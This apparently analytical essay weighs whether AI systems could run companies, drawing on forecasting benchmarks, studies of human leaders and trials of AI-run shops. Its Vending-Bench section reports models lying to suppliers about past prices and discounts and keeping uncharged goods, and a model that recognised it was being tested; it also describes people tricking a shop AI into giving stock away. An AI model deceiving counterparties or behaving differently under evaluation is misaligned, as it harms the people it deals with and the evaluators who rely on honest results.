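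The calculation was right, but its assumptions were too pessimistic. Most mistakes in *Pokémon Red* waste time without ending the game, and the same is true of most mistakes in an office. If the AI notices and fixes nine out of ten otherwise fatal errors, the risk at each step falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 0.6% to 61%. Trainers can also give rewards along the way. Even at the original 5% risk, an AI has a 60% chance of completing the first ten steps, so it would learn a great deal from a reward at that point.

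If each step carries a 5% risk of a fatal error, an AI has an even chance of completing about 14 steps. Cutting that risk to 0.5% raises the number to about 138. In a chaotic system, however, a tenfold gain in precision extends the prediction horizon by only $2.3/\lambda$. AI systems could therefore become much better at finishing long tasks without becoming much better at predicting the distant future.

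Programming tasks and games are more like engineering than strategy, because a computer can check the result. Chief executives also plan much further ahead than a day, so trials in which AI systems run businesses for months are a closer test.

### How AI systems compare with expert forecasters

If the future quickly becomes unpredictable, even a very capable AI should not beat the best human forecasters by much. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and similar websites. In April 2026 the superforecasters still led the best AI system on the market questions, by 80.3 points to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. A perfect forecaster would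 score 100, and one who always answered 50% would score 50.

AI systems closed the gap with superforecasters within months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI had also become the first to rank above them on market questions, and by 11 August it led them by 76.6 to 75.6.

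Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the July announcement. Its *Not So Fast* pointed out that the superforecasters had made their forecasts in a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving and answering new questions. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for this statistically, but agrees that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

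The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions. In its tournaments, ten professional forecasters compete as a team against the ten best bots. One question from spring 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question, where zero means a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better.

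| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

For example, if the professionals gave a 70% chance to something that then happened on a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave it 57%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 69.8%. The latest difference is far too small to be statistically significant, although four of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

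Some experts have changed their minds. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, withdrew his earlier view that language models were not close to human performance. On 20 August a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. (He has been working with an AI forecasting company.)

AI is far better than people in some parts of mathematics but only about as good as the best of them at forecasting. This is roughly what Barak and Edelman's argument implies, so their premise about diminishing returns has held up better than their premise about dead ends. However, forecasting bots may keep improving past the human level. Their score rose from −20 to about zero in a year, and a score of +20 next year would be strong evidence against a ceiling near human ability.

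ForecastBench may also leave little room for a better forecaster to stand out. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so their outcomes already looked nearly certain. Forecasters also see a recent market price before they answer, and anyone who copied it would score about 70.9. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None clearly beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

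An AI can still be useful without beating the market. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system whose forecasts, when combined with the market's, were more accurate than the market's alone. This gives some support to the approach of the first of Barak and Edelman's two firms, where an AI adviser adds to human judgment instead of replacing it.

### The questions that planners ask

Most of these results concern events a few weeks or months away. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but Good Judgment noted in April that those with known answers are mostly the shortest-range ones. A proper experiment on ten-year forecasts would take at least ten years. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* discusses this difficulty. So the tournaments cannot yet show whether AI does worse relative to people on events further in the future, which is what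 Barak and Edelman's argument is about.

Good short-term forecasters may also have habits that mislead them over longer periods. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives the example of expecting things to change more slowly than people think, which works for next month but may not for the next decade. It may already be failing for AI. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. For example, he writes that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous mathematical problems, before the end of the year.

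A chief executive also needs conditional forecasts, such as what will happen if the firm cuts its price, but most tournament questions are not conditional. Alexander reports that the AI systems of about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts he spoke to thought that AI was still worse at these than the top superforecasters, but expected it to improve gradually.

Even a correct answer to such a question can mislead a planner, just as the sales records could mislead the firm that raised its prices only in busy weeks. For example, a bad economy in 2027 may be likely if the Democrats win the 2026 election, but only because a bad economy in 2026 would help them win and would then continue whatever they did. Alexander describes a plan to test whether AI systems understand cause and effect in Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations. Researchers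 can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. A good result would be encouraging for the prospect of an AI executive, but because Freeciv's rules are fixed, it would not settle how the AI would do in a real market.

### Small advantages over many decisions

An AI might not need to predict much further ahead than its rivals if it made frequent decisions that were slightly better on average. Suppose two firms face the same series of decisions, all equally important and independent of one another, and the AI's firm does better 52% of the time. After 1,000 decisions, it has about an 89% chance of being ahead. Casinos reliably profit from similarly small advantages without predicting individual spins of the roulette wheel.

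Real decisions are less independent than spins of a wheel, especially when one AI makes them all. Different managers make different mistakes, and some of these cancel out, but a model that overestimates customer loyalty will do so in every shop at once. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes this as a shift from idiosyncratic human error to systematic model error, and says that whether it improves accuracy depends on the setting.

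A large company makes thousands of small decisions about prices, stock and staff, but the human chief executive in Barak and Edelman's first firm could leave most of those to AI too. The two firms would then differ mainly in the decisions she kept for herself, such as whether to buy a competitor or close a division. She might make 25 of these in her career. With the same 52% advantage on each, the AI's firm would have only a 58% chance of coming out ahead.

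## What outstanding human leaders show

Nobody can see ten years ahead, yet some people have built enormous companies or pushed difficult laws through a hostile legislature. Their careers suggest a simple argument about AI:

1. Some people have built great companies or changed important laws.
2. They did it with a human brain and the experience of one lifetime.
3. So a mind at least as able could do it too.

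The argument shows that the skill is possible. It also limits how much experience the skill can require. Someone who works 50 hours a week for 20 years gets about 50,000 hours of practice, whereas AlphaZero played 44 million games to learn chess. But the conclusion drops the lifetime of experience that the second premise mentions. All that strictly follows is that an equally able mind could do as well with similar experience and similar opportunities, and the AI chief executive has just arrived from a data centre. (Ngo's argument from evolution has the same gap.)

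### Five feats that look like magic

*Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low*, a 2025 forum post, argues from the feats of five people that if human intelligence can do this much, artificial intelligence should surprise us even more. Trevor Rainbolt, who plays a game of guessing where photographs were taken, recognised Jordan from its pavement alone. The artist Stephen Wiltshire drew New York on a nineteen-foot sheet after 20 minutes in a helicopter, with the right number of windows. Magnus Carlsen has played chess blindfolded against ten people. The Mexican drug trafficker Joaquín Guzmán, known as El Chapo, ran his business from prison. The FBI negotiator Chris Voss persuaded two armed bank robbers by phone to surrender.

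Computers have beaten people at chess and at remembering images for decades, and according to one reader, AI systems trained for Rainbolt's game overtook him years ago. The two feats that involve other people matter more here, but they seem less extraordinary once the circumstances are known. Readers pointed out that Guzmán's brother ran the cartel while he was in prison, and that associates brought suitcases of cash to bribe the guards. The robbers probably had nothing to gain by holding out. Getting frightened, armed people to act in their own interest is a rare skill, and an AI dealing with an angry supplier would need something like it. But it is easier than persuading people to act against their interests.

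Another reader thought the post had understated its case, because a person with one extreme skill is fairly normal, but nobody has met a mind that had all such skills and could use them in a thousand places at once. A sceptic replied that this assumes most of the conclusion, since no human has acquired several such skills, and Rainbolt credits deliberate practice for his skill.

### Recognition and mental simulation

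Kaj Sotala, then at the Foundational Research Institute, gives the analogy a firmer basis in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) by examining what human expertise consists of. He concludes that it has two main parts. Experts recognise patterns they have met before, and when a situation is unfamiliar, they mentally simulate how it arose and what each action would do.

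His best example of recognition is a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that size. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and moments later the floor collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't known about. He first attributed the decision to extrasensory perception. A chief executive may similarly sense that something is wrong at a sales meeting before she can say what.

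Sotala expects AI to have its clearest advantage in mental simulation. People's simulations usually involve only about three causes and six steps. One professor forecast Poland's change to a market economy fairly accurately using just inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. His forecast was off because the government closed unproductive plants more cautiously than it had promised. An AI could add that caution to its model along with thousands of other factors, though each would be another possible source of error.

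Sotala also points out that superforecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than other forecasters about events 100 days away. This suggests that ordinary human ability is some way below the limit, but not that the limit is far off, because the accuracy of forecasts about world politics falls towards chance at three to five years.

Recognition is harder to acquire because it takes practice with feedback. Sotala argues that some of the feedback can come from records. Serious chess players spend more time studying published games than playing. They cover up a grandmaster's next move, guess it and check. An AI could do the same with the vast amount of human conversation online.

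Lyndon Johnson, the American president who got the Civil Rights Act of 1964 passed, secretly recorded hundreds of hours of his phone calls, some with members of Congress. The AI lobbyist could pause each recording, predict the reply and check its guess, and it could look up how the member later voted. This is much closer to practice than reading a biography. But the lobbyist couldn't try a different approach and see the response, as a chess student can by playing out a different move against a computer. If it thinks Johnson should have offered a senator a dam instead of a judgeship, it can't learn from the recordings what the senator would have answered.

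### How much experience leaders need

Data on American founders don't support the popular idea that talent can do without experience. In *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, Azoulay, Jones and colleagues (2020) used official records on American companies and found that the founders of the fastest-growing one in a thousand were 45 on average when they started. Founders who had previously worked in the same industry succeeded at much higher rates. Founders overall averaged 42, according to *When It Comes to Entrepreneurs, Youth Isn't Everything*, NBER's summary of the research, which covered 2.7 million people.

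Experience may be only part of the explanation. A 45-year-old who has spent twenty years in an industry also has savings and knows possible customers, which would help her even if she had learned nothing in those years. An AI would lack these advantages too.

Some leaders have succeeded very young, without decades of professional practice. William Pitt became British prime minister in 1783, at 24, and held the post for 17 years. Mark Zuckerberg launched Facebook at 19. But Pitt's father, also a prime minister, had trained him in public speaking since childhood, and Pitt had already sat in Parliament for almost three years. He also lost repeated votes in his first months as prime minister and stayed in office because George III supported him. Zuckerberg began with a website for students at one university and learned to manage as the company grew. An AI put in charge of a large manufacturer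 would have less room for early mistakes, unless its board was willing to tolerate them.

How much an executive learns from experience depends on the kind of decision. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied the successes of firefighters and nurses, expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain regular clues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough opportunity to learn them. Chess and nursing premature babies meet both conditions, but picking individual shares does not, because a share's price already reflects any public clue to its future.

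Chief executives work in both kinds of environment. A manager who runs a meeting every day sees within minutes whether people accept a decision, so she can become very good at reading them. She gets far less feedback on acquisitions. In *Strategic decisions*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview with the two psychologists, Klein said that major decisions such as acquisitions do not meet the first condition but have enough structure for intuition to be worth considering. Kahneman worried more about overconfidence.

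The AI's inexperience therefore matters less in strategy than it might seem. If an executive learns little about acquisitions from 20 years of making them, a newcomer isn't far behind. The same may be true of hiring. Sotala reproduces a list that sorts professions by how well their experienced members perform, and people who select staff are on the bad side, along with stockbrokers and intelligence analysts.

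Experience can teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so he was infecting them himself. Similarly, a chief executive who expects a division to fail and cuts its budget can cause the failure, then wrongly take it as proof of good judgment.

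A formula built only from experts' judgments can sometimes beat the experts. In a study that Kahneman and Klein cite, 29 clinicians used personality tests to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher built a formula to imitate each clinician's choices, then tested both on new cases. The formula nearly always did better. It had no extra information, but it always gave the same answer to the same evidence, which the clinicians did not. An AI might therefore improve a company's hiring from its first week by applying the experienced managers' own standards consistently. It would need records of how they had judged earlier candidates, and this method would not help with a decision that nobody at the company had faced before.

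Klein also mentions Lou Gerstner, who took over IBM without understanding the computer industry. He did not pretend to understand it, and people trusted him very quickly. Gerstner had already led other large companies, so his success shows that management skill can transfer between industries, but not that someone can manage without any practice.

### How many great leaders were lucky

Suppose 10,000 equally able founders each face ten important decisions, with an even chance of getting each one right. About ten founders will get all ten right. Journalists will write books about the vision of these founders, who have no more skill than the other 9,990. Kahneman and Klein think many of the successes celebrated in business books owe more to luck than to genius. Kahneman adds that companies tend to choose lucky risk-takers as leaders, because a run of good results makes people look wise and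 confident.

Real founders differ in ability. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 are unusually good and have a 70% chance of getting each decision right. About three of them will have a perfect record, along with about ten of the others. A perfect record raises the chance that a founder is one of the good ones from 1% to 23%, so it is evidence of skill, but most founders with perfect records are still ordinary.

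Repeated success in different circumstances suggests skill rather than luck. A writer on an online forum looked for politicians with such a record and found none. Even famous leaders had risen to power only once or twice, and the writer suspected that most were the right person at the right time. In business, Barak and Edelman point to Steve Jobs, who was far more successful at Apple than at NeXT, his other computer company.

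Repeated success is a demanding test, though. In the example above, a founder who is better than the rest has only a 2.8% chance of a perfect record, so hardly any will manage it twice. Politicians also get few chances, since a successful president does not usually go on to lead another country. Jobs is a doubtful example for the sceptics, because Apple bought NeXT in 1996, built its later operating system on NeXT's software and, with Jobs back in charge, became far more successful than before.

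If luck explains much of what great founders achieved, an AI with exactly their skill would probably not match their results. But it could make more attempts. Ten thousand copies running small companies would also produce about ten perfect records, though someone would have to fund the other companies too.

### Whether political skill has a low ceiling

The same forum writer doubts that political talent can go far above the human level, because each activity has a skill ceiling, a level beyond which more ability doesn't improve results. A bright child can reach the ceiling in tic-tac-toe in an afternoon. Medicine and law have higher ceilings, and chess and mathematics have ceilings so high that a few people are far better than everyone else. The writer thinks very high ceilings mostly occur where the rules are clear and there is little noise. Persuasion lacks clear rules and involves a lot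 of noise, and people also resist it. In selling, for example, the writer thinks that beyond a fairly basic level of skill, finding the right customers and approaching a lot of them matters most.

Barak and Edelman are sceptical about manipulation for a similar reason. They point out that an adult is far more intelligent than a dog but may still fail to talk it into giving up a bone.

Readers of the forum post offered Lyndon Johnson as a counterexample. He became leader of the Senate's Democratic majority at 46, after six years as a senator, and in 1957 he got the first civil rights law since the 1870s through a chamber where southern opponents had blocked such laws for decades. Robert Caro, his biographer, attributes much of this to his exceptional skill at finding out what each senator wanted and feared. Johnson's record makes it hard to believe that the ceiling is near the level of an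 ordinary politician, though it doesn't show how far the ceiling is above his own level.

A noisy field can still have a high ceiling for skill. In poker, according to Kahneman and Klein, skill reliably improves the odds, although the best player often loses a hand. Better theory can also raise the ceiling. Sotala notes that weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until better theory let forecasters use clues that had always been there. He suspects that predictions about individual people could improve in the same way, since software could already judge personality from Facebook likes slightly more accurately than friends could. The comparison with the dog and the bone is also slightly unfair, because a lobbyist can offer a legislator something in return and describe it precisely, while a person can't explain a trade to a dog.

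### What intelligence tests show about leaders

Barak and Edelman's best evidence against the analogy comes from intelligence tests that the Swedish army gave to young men. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues matched the scores to the men's later occupations. The table shows each group's annual earnings and how many standard deviations its average score was above the average for all men.

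| Occupation | Score above average | Earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

The typical chief executive of a large company scored higher on cognitive ability than about 80% of men, and the typical doctor higher than about 88%. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, companies would choose their leaders from the top 0.1%. Large companies pay their chief executives three times what doctors earn, so they could presumably afford higher scorers if that were worth the money.

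The table also contains some evidence for the other side. Chief executives of larger companies have higher scores, so either intelligence is more useful in bigger jobs or it helps people get them.

A moderate average is also what we should expect if intelligence is one of several things that matter. Suppose success depends equally on $n$ unrelated traits, such as intelligence, charm, stamina and family connections, and only the best one in a thousand by total score become chief executives. Their average intelligence, in standard deviations above the mean, is then about

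$$\frac{3.37}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With ten traits, this is about 1.1, fairly close to the Swedish figure. Yet in this model, a cleverer person always does better than an equally charming and energetic rival. The average is low because very few people are exceptional at everything.

Under this model, a candidate who was average in the other nine traits would need intelligence almost ten standard deviations above the mean to reach the top one in a thousand overall. No human is close to that, but a superintelligence might be. This assumes that extra intelligence can make up for a lack of charm or connections. If a chief executive needs a minimum of each, even that much intelligence would not be enough.

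Other evidence suggests that more ability keeps helping even at the top of the human range. Sotala cites a long-running American study of exceptionally gifted children. Among those in the lowest quarter of the top 1%, 3.8% later earned a patent and 0.4% got tenure at a leading university, compared with 7.5% and 3% in the highest quarter. However, these are achievements in science and engineering, where Barak and Edelman already expect intelligence to help.

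Several readers of Barak and Edelman's essay raised the more basic objection that the Swedish data compare people only with other people, who are all quite similar relative to the range of possible minds. Height may do little to predict who scores most among professional basketball players, but a player four metres tall would still change the game. Barak and Edelman do not expect a second leap like the one from apes to humans. They compare human minds to computers, which can all run the same programs above a certain level of complexity, so that beyond it the resources of the whole system are what matter. They think Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he was born later and had more work to build on, not because he was cleverer.

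We can learn little about speed from that comparison. Two computers may be able to run the same programs even though one is a million times faster, and speed matters in work with deadlines, such as a takeover bid. The Swedish scores show that companies can do well without brilliant leaders, but we can't use them to predict what a mind far outside the human range would achieve.

### Whether leaders change results at all

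If companies and countries did equally well whoever led them, the AI's skill as a leader would hardly matter. It is hard to tell from ordinary changes of leader whether leaders affect results, because results also affect who stays in power. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* notes that coups are less likely when growth is good and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election in a recession.

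Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office, since a heart attack or a plane crash usually has nothing to do with the economy. They collected data on 1,108 leaders of 130 countries. Illness killed 65 of them in office and accidents killed another 12, according to a Kellogg Insight article about the research, also titled *Do Leaders Matter?* Economic growth tended to change after these deaths by more than chance would explain. The effect was strongest in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints.

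The effect was also large. *Leader Value Added*, a later World Bank paper, reports that the standard deviation of leaders' contributions in Jones and Olken's results was about 1.5 percentage points of annual growth. After ten years, a country whose leader is one standard deviation better than average would be about 16% richer than it would be under an average leader. But the paper notes that one can infer little about any particular leader from these results.

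The economist Morten Bennedsen and colleagues studied companies in a similar way, using hospital stays by Danish chief executives. Profits fell while the chief executives were away, but hospital stays by other senior managers had no comparable effect.

These studies show that who is in charge affects what happens, but they don't show that the effect comes from skill. A dictator who starts a pointless war lowers growth, and a firm may suffer while its chief executive is ill simply because nobody else can sign a contract. The studies also suggest that an AI's influence would depend heavily on how much authority people gave it.

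### Power that comes from position

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many different areas. The other person replied that, by that definition, Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes that he had really defined power. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people don't have the most of it. He thinks a president is powerful mainly because the president's authority comes from a government that hundreds of millions of people accept as legitimate.

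Lyndon Johnson left the Senate in 1961 to become vice president. He had the same mind and more experience, but he had little influence on legislation for almost three years. Then John F. Kennedy's assassination made him president, and the Civil Rights Act passed within eight months. Johnson's skill mattered, since another president might have failed to get the act passed, but it had achieved very little while he was vice president.

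*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, another forum post, calls this "keyholder" power. A billionaire can move money because banks honour her signature, while a cleverer person who signed the same cheque would get nothing. The post describes intelligence as a way to gain access that nobody meant to give, as a hacker does. It leaves open whether any individual has ever gained a great deal of power suddenly in this way, but predicts that a sufficiently superior AI could.

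Some people have made smaller jumps. A reader of the post about magic mentioned Sergei Nechayev, a Russian revolutionary whom the tsar's government held in a fortress in St Petersburg. He won over his guards by talking to them, and they carried his messages to a terrorist group outside. Unlike Guzmán, he had no fortune to bribe them with. But he was still a prisoner in the fortress when he died in 1882.

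Patel expects intelligence to matter more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain became powerful partly because it had many people like him. Patel therefore imagines automated companies winning through ordinary competition, rather than one AI outwitting everyone.

Patel's distinction between individuals and groups may make AI more worrying. One reader replied that an AI would run as thousands of nearly identical copies working towards the same goals. If Trevithick's problem was that he was only one man, such an AI would not have it. Patel's argument is strongest against the idea of a single genius who talks his way to the top, and much weaker against an organisation of AI systems that already has customers and money.

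### What an AI would have, and what it would lack

Every leader in these examples had one body and a normal human memory. Suppose the manufacturer has 5,000 employees. If its human chief executive spent 50 hours a week talking to them, for half an hour each, she would need 50 weeks to reach everyone. Copies of the AI could hold all the conversations in one afternoon. If they shared a memory, the AI would know by evening if eleven people in different factories had mentioned the same faulty valve.

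The AI would also have read far more than any leader. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker takes in about two million words or pieces of words a year on the job. A modest amount of training data for a language model is a trillion, which is equivalent to 500,000 years of work at that rate. The AI could also think through a supplier's offer a thousand times between two sentences of a phone call. Speed and copies would help less when it had to wait for other people.

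The AI would lack much of what made the human leaders effective. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every company director to be a natural person, and nobody can elect an AI to a legislature. A supplier who has known the previous chief executive for 20 years may deliver early as a favour to her, but he has no such relationship with the AI. Johnson could remind a senator of a promise made years before, while an AI lobbyist would have no past favours to call in and no record to show legislators that it keeps its word.

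The AI could get some of these things from people. The AI chief executive has thousands of employees, including lawyers who can sign on the company's behalf. The AI lobbyist, with a budget, could hire a former senator whose calls the committee members return. It would then depend on her account of those calls and have to work out when she was telling it only what it wanted to hear.

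## How AI systems have done at running businesses

Since early 2025, AI systems have run simulated companies, and then real shops and start-ups with real money. These businesses are tiny compared with the manufacturer, but running them involves some of the same work, such as setting prices, bargaining with suppliers and remembering promises made months ago.

### A vending machine for a simulated year

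In February 2025, Andon Labs, which tests how AI agents behave in business, released Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an AI orders stock for a vending machine, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each task is simple, but a run lasts for more than 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words). *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but that every model had some runs that went badly wrong. A model would misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, then sometimes get stuck in a loop of irrelevant messages, from which it rarely recovered. The breakdowns did not clearly coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so lack of memory was probably not the cause.

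The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. The AI starts with $500 and has a simulated year to end up with as much money as possible. It searches the internet for wholesalers and negotiates with them by email. Some quote absurd prices or try to cheat it, and reliable ones can go out of business. Customers may demand refunds at any time. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week.

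The table shows average results over five or six runs, mostly from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026).

| Model | Money at the end of the year |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |
| Grok 4.5 | $3,887 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
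| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |

Most of these models multiplied their money at least tenfold, but they may still be far from the best possible score. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. That is four times what GPT-6 Astra earned, though it is an estimate, not a human player's actual score. The best AI score has been rising by about $822 a month and at that pace would take almost five more years to reach $63,000.

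A model's ability in other fields is a poor guide to its score on Vending-Bench 2. DoNews, in *“话痨”Fable 5.2* (2026), reports that 1,000 copies of Claude Fable 5.2 wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about 30 hours, but the same model came 12th on the benchmark. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the model realized it was being tested and recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product had a reference price, a basic level of sales and a fixed sensitivity to price. When a supplier went bankrupt, the model suspected a trap. It bargained weakly and missed wholesale discounts because it placed only small orders. Its score is hard to interpret because it might act differently if it believed the business was real.

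Some models made money by lying to suppliers. Opus 5.5 once took the prices it had paid its previous distributor, reduced them by about 21%, and told a new supplier that the distributor had charged these lower prices for months. In another run, after its supplier refused a discount, it told a competing supplier that it was already getting that discount, and the competitor matched it. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied. Real wholesalers may know one another and remember who cheated them, so lies that worked in the simulation could backfire in a real business.

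### Simulated companies with more to manage

In 2024 researchers at the University of Cambridge had GPT-4o run a simulated car company and compared it with 344 people, including students and senior bank executives. GPT-4o did better than the best of them on most measures, such as profit and market share. However, the simulated board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the best students, because it coped badly with sudden shocks such as a collapse in demand during a pandemic. GPT-4o is several generations old, but shareholders would want to avoid its pattern of good average results and early dismissal.

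A newer test called CEO-Bench gives the AI a fictional software company, NovaMind, with $1 million and no customers. The AI runs the company through 34 software tools and a database of 19 tables, and writes its own programs to analyse the data, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. Only three models had more than their starting capital after 500 days. Most of the others would have ended with more money if they had done nothing, unless the simulation includes large unavoidable costs.

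### The shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The AI, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock and what to charge, and customers could talk to it on the company's messaging system. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, acted as the wholesalers.

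Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an AI shopkeeper, Claudius, that lost money even though it was good at finding suppliers. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount although they made up about 99% of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It also claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

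Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes a business that was doing much better. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, had taken over, and they had software for tracking customers and could see what each item had cost. Few weeks now ended in a loss, and the business had expanded to New York and London. Anthropic also found that bureaucracy helped. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which usually led to higher prices and longer waits.

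Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive, called Seymour Cash, to impose some discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. On some nights the two AIs exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite Cash. Cash and Claudius were the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, so Cash was less of a check on Claudius than one person would be on another. For example, neither saw a problem when an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

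Customers who set out to deceive the AI did the most damage. One persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that his whole department had voted on a name for the chief executive, and Claudius announced that a member of staff had been elected to the post. Anthropic later lent the system to the *Wall Street Journal*, whose reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock and bankrupted it, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

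Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reported that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from its staff. In June 2026 the company's co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the office machine was doing so well it had become a bit boring, and that he didn't think humans could do much better. Andon Labs has an interest in that conclusion, since it now offers a platform for running companies with AI. The office was also an unusually easy market by then. The customers were in the same building, they knew about the machine, and many had grown tired of trying to trick it.

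### A shop and a café open to the public

Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, had to attract strangers. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave an AI manager called Luna, which runs on Claude, a credit card and $100,000. Five months later $60,000 was left, and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. A journalist from the news site SFGate, quoted by Slashdot, visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers. The shop stocked a mixture of board games, paperbacks and soap dispensers. He had to order a soda from Luna over a telephone, and Luna at first mistook his order for a lollipop.

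New shops often lose money at first, and part of the $40,000 may have gone on fittings and stock. Choosing stock seems to be the more basic problem, because the shop's records would not show what passers-by had hoped to find there.

Luna's human staff do much of the managing. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that the job was almost like running the store himself, with an AI that had a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions because following them would leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also keeps mistaking an electrical cover for a loose coaster in photographs of the floor and asking him to pick it up. He still calls Luna a "decent manager" because it is flexible when employees need time off. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten its own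 attendance policy and needed a reminder before it acted.

Early results can be misleading. Two weeks after Andon Labs handed a café in Stockholm to an AI called Mona, a trade news site summed up the experiment as *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026). But ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Google's Gemini lost $6,000 running the café before a GPT model replaced it. It can take months to find out whether a busy café is covering its costs.

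### Finding the first customer

Other trials have asked AI systems to find customers for online businesses that started with few or none. Bottleneck Labs, a research company, gave GPT-5.6 Sol an existing iPhone app with 61 users, some money and a computer, and told it to grow the business as much as possible in 24 hours. The model made sensible improvements to the app's code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that it gained five users and no revenue. Its cash fell by about $100, and the company puts the total loss at $447, presumably including the cost of running the model.

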